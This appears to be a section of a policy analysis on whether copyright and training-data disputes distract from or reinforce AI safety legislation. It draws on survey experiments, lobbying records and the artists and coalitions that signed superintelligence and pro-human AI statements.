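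Combining safety and training-data measures in one bill can gain or lose votes. Suppose 45 of 100 legislators support a testing duty for frontier models and 45 support disclosure of training data, including 20 who support both. Neither measure can pass alone. A combined bill could get 70 votes if everyone who supports either measure accepts the other, but only 20 if legislators reject any bill containing a measure they don't support. To reach 51, its sponsors must win over 31 of the 50 legislators who support only one measure.

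Whether those 31 stay loyal depends partly on why the sponsors joined the issues. In 1980, Ernst Haas, who studied international negotiations, distinguished tactical linkage, in which negotiators join unrelated issues to win concessions, from substantive linkage, in which they believe the issues belong together. The link between copyright and catastrophic risk is mostly tactical. Supporters of one have little reason to defend the other if they can get what they want separately, as xAI did when it signed only the safety chapter of the EU code.

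### What survey experiments show

The best experiments on distraction test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

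Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. In February, participants rated what AI was capable of causing. In May, they rated how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be, and in June they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

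| What people rated after reading about existential risk | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, just short of significance | +0.11, not significant |

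(Significance here is after correction for the large number of tests. The earlier study is February's for capability and May's for the other two ratings.)

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which did not recur in the larger June study. In that study, participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

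These results bear only indirectly on copyright, because the article's examples of immediate harm are bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses, not the copying of books. Hoes and Gilardi also tested whether reading about existential risk reduces concern about immediate harms, while the claim about data grievances concerns the reverse effect. They did collect some of the data needed to test that reverse effect, because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential ones. They plot those ratings but do not estimate the effect, which another researcher could calculate from the public data. No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading about unlicensed training makes people less worried about catastrophe.

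The closest research to this question is a study of campaign messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. If they are right, complaints about copied books might draw people into AI politics who would ignore a warning about extinction. But the study compared ways of raising concern about AI in general, and did not measure whether people who became concerned then supported rules on catastrophic risk.

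Even a perfect survey experiment would leave part of the question open. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A drafting team has limited hours, so time spent on copyright may leave less for nerve agents, even if voters can worry about both.

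Opinion polls have a similar limit. In a poll of 1,004 likely American voters published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles from a broad coalition, 69% wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence until developers prove it safe, and 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI. The published results include no figure for copyright. Because people could support every proposal at once, the poll doesn't show which one they would give up.

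### Counting documents and lobbyists

Official documents give a rough measure of institutional attention. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 684 federal AI documents, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. Of these, 184 mentioned the risk of AI compromising people's privacy, 123 mentioned AI with dangerous capabilities, and only 38 mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Just 16 mentioned AI devaluing human work, a category that covers art, music and writing, and none of those 16 described a detailed remedy.

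Creative work is therefore unlikely to have pushed dangerous capabilities off the federal agenda. But the classification has no category for copyright, so it could miss bills that would only require developers to disclose or license their training data. It also gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order. And a six-year total can't show whether attention to one subject fell as attention to the other rose, which would be the sign of crowding out.

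Lobbying records should help answer this question, since American lobbyists must report the subjects they discuss. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for Public Citizen, counted 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists and up from 1,332 in 2022. Media and entertainment companies were the second-largest industry group, with 434 lobbyists. But that group includes Meta and Google, which hired about 100 AI lobbyists between them and have an interest in weaker copyright rules, so the figure overstates the size of the copyright lobby.

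Developers do lobby on copyright. OpenAI, Meta and Google all listed it among their lobbying topics for the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's topics included military procurement, national security and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI listed copyright again in the second quarter, when it spent a record $1.2 million on lobbying, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

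A copyright fight is unlikely to help safety rules by keeping AI companies' lobbyists too busy to oppose them, given how much the companies spend. Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying in a single quarter and could afford to argue about both subjects.

Lobbying filings don't show how much effort went into each topic. Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* cites a late 2024 report in which Microsoft disclosed paying a lobbying firm $60,000. The report lists AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance together, with no indication of how much time the lobbyists spent on each. Searching for "safety" doesn't solve the problem, because lobbyists use the word for protecting children online as well as for controlling advanced AI.

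The fight over state laws is just as hard to classify, because the moratorium that Congress debated in 2025 would have blocked state laws on both training data and frontier safety. Federal pre-emption was a dominant lobbying subject that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026).

News coverage would be another useful measure only if someone counted stories about copyright and about catastrophic risk separately each month and compared the counts with the progress of bills.

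### Who accuses whom of distraction

In public debate, the usual accusation is that talk of catastrophic risk draws attention away from harms that people can already demonstrate. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes and criticises, told people to stop talking about AI doomsday and called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. The researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year. In Hoes and Gilardi's summary of the argument, critics also say that such talk suits technology companies. An illustrator whose pictures are in a training set has a strong version of this complaint, because she can identify both her loss and the company responsible.

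Britain's House of Lords has said that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The immediate issues in that account are security risks such as cyberattacks and terrorist content, so this reasoning would not necessarily put copyright first either.

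*Big Bang, Low Bar*, by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and argues for assuming that any claim of distraction is false until someone shows otherwise. Given the experiments, that is a reasonable starting point for public opinion, but it is less safe for a ministry whose one team of lawyers must handle both issues.

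Both accusations of distraction assume that political attention is fixed, so that time spent on extinction risk harms artists and time spent on artists makes catastrophe more likely. If attention can grow, neither accusation holds. A critic who thinks that only the other side's cause is a distraction needs to explain why that cause takes attention from their own but not the reverse.

People who want safety rules worry more about losing control of the agenda than about copyright itself. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, Leicht argued that a mass movement would have to recruit people through fears about jobs, inequality, the environment and big technology companies. These causes have simpler demands and more visible victories than AI safety, where the best policy keeps changing and nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Leicht expected these causes to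 take over the movement, so that politicians could satisfy it with rules that did little for safety.

Leicht's essay leaves safety groups free to work with artists. It recommends separate organisations for particular constituencies, each with its own narrow issue, and gives "artists and copyright" as an example. Its model is Encode, a youth group that worked on laws against child abuse images and later co-sponsored California's SB 53. Such groups could support one another in individual campaigns without sharing a platform. Something similar happened in 2025, when musicians, governors and child-safety groups opposed the moratorium clause for different reasons.

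Others disagree about whether safety groups should support artists' demands over data. Opponents of an alliance argue that strict copyright law could deny researchers material they need to make models safer, and that a badly aimed law would be hard to repeal. Supporters have proposed that people worried about extinction help pay for creators' lawsuits, arguing that a shortage of lawful data would slow every developer at once. The lawsuits have not had that effect so far. For example, Anthropic's settlement over pirated books did not require it to stop training.

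### Artists against superintelligence

The campaigns that most openly combine these causes operate outside legislatures. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

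The artists among them include the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Stephen Fry, the musicians Kate Bush, Grimes and will.i.am, and the film director Daniel Kwan, according to TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development*. The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, also lists the actress Natasha Lyonne. These accounts name individual artists, not unions, record companies or authors' associations.

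Several of the same people are active in the training-data dispute. Bush had joined the British campaign against the copyright opt-out. The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* reports that Gordon-Levitt and Kwan helped found the Creators Coalition on AI, which wants consent and fair pay for creative work used in training. Lyonne signed up to it, and Mark Ruffalo, who had backed California's SB 1047, also supports it.

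Few of the many artists who have protested about copying also signed the superintelligence statement. Thousands signed a letter against unlicensed training in October 2024. Fortune's *AI sparks backlash from ABBA, Radiohead, and The Cure* (2024) names members of those bands, the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and the actors Julianne Moore, Kevin Bacon and Rosario Dawson, none of whom appears in the accounts of the superintelligence statement. However, those accounts mention only a few famous signatories, so comparing the full lists might reveal more people in common.

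Gordon-Levitt's reasons show how anger can carry over from one issue to another. In a video about the statement, he said that companies want AI that imitates people because it will make more money, and that it would "seduce your kids" and undermine democracy. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the threat to creators comes from companies' "unethical business practices", not from the technology. He objects to the same companies in both campaigns. Fry instead made an ordinary safety argument, which can be explained without a dispute over training data. In the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, he said that superintelligence would be a power people "could neither understand nor control".

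Creators' organisations joined the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. Its signatories include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Professional Audiobook Narrators Association and Ed Newton-Rex, whose organisation Fairly Trained certifies AI companies that license their training data. Safety groups such as ControlAI, Encode and PauseAI also signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.

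| | Demands on extreme risk | Demands on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Artists' letter, October 2024 | None | No unlicensed use of creative works |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A conditional ban on superintelligence | None |
| Creators Coalition on AI | None among its four main issues | Consent and fair pay |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | A conditional ban, off-switches, independent oversight | A right to see, correct and delete personal data in training sets |

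The declaration has 34 principles, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). They address the privacy complaint about training data, but none covers copyright or payment. The preamble warns of AI replacing people "as creators", a warning artists can support without the other signatories having to take a position on fair use.

Signing a declaration commits an organisation to very little. Later the same month, SAG-AFTRA said it "strongly supports" the White House's legislative framework, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework*. The union welcomed the framework's recognition that human creativity needs protection. But the framework also asked Congress to override state AI laws and not to create a new regulator, which fits poorly with the declaration's demand for independent oversight.

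Street protests bring together a similar mix of people. In early 2026, protesters in London marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI Global, told them that they had come with different concerns, including safety, labour and art, but had all reached the conclusion "slow down", according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The slogan is broad enough for everyone to share, but it leaves open whether legislators should begin with a licensing rule or a testing duty. Another Transformer article, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, sees little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and researchers who write about the singularity.

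### What legislators would have done anyway

Policymakers in Brussels, London, Washington and Sacramento all debated frontier AI and training data at the same time, so there is no legislature that debated only frontier AI to compare them with. The release of ChatGPT intensified both debates, and the number of AI lobbyists, flat from 2020 to 2022, rose by two-thirds in 2023. If attention to copyright and to catastrophic risk grew together after that, each may have helped the other, or both may only have grown with the technology.

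Even for the British safety bill, the best-documented delay, it is hard to tell how much time copyright added. The bill was already late when ministers linked the two subjects, and they may not have known themselves when they would otherwise have introduced it.

Failed bills can also be misleading evidence, because legislators rarely have to say which clause turned them against a bill, and a safety clause that a minister abandoned before drafting leaves no public trace. Cabinet papers and negotiators' notes may eventually show some of these decisions, but an experiment could help sooner. Researchers could show legislators or their staff the same safety bill with and without a training-data clause, and ask whether they would support it and how soon they would schedule it. This would measure how bundling the two issues affects stated support, but not how the same people would act under pressure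 from lobbyists, party leaders and a crowded calendar.
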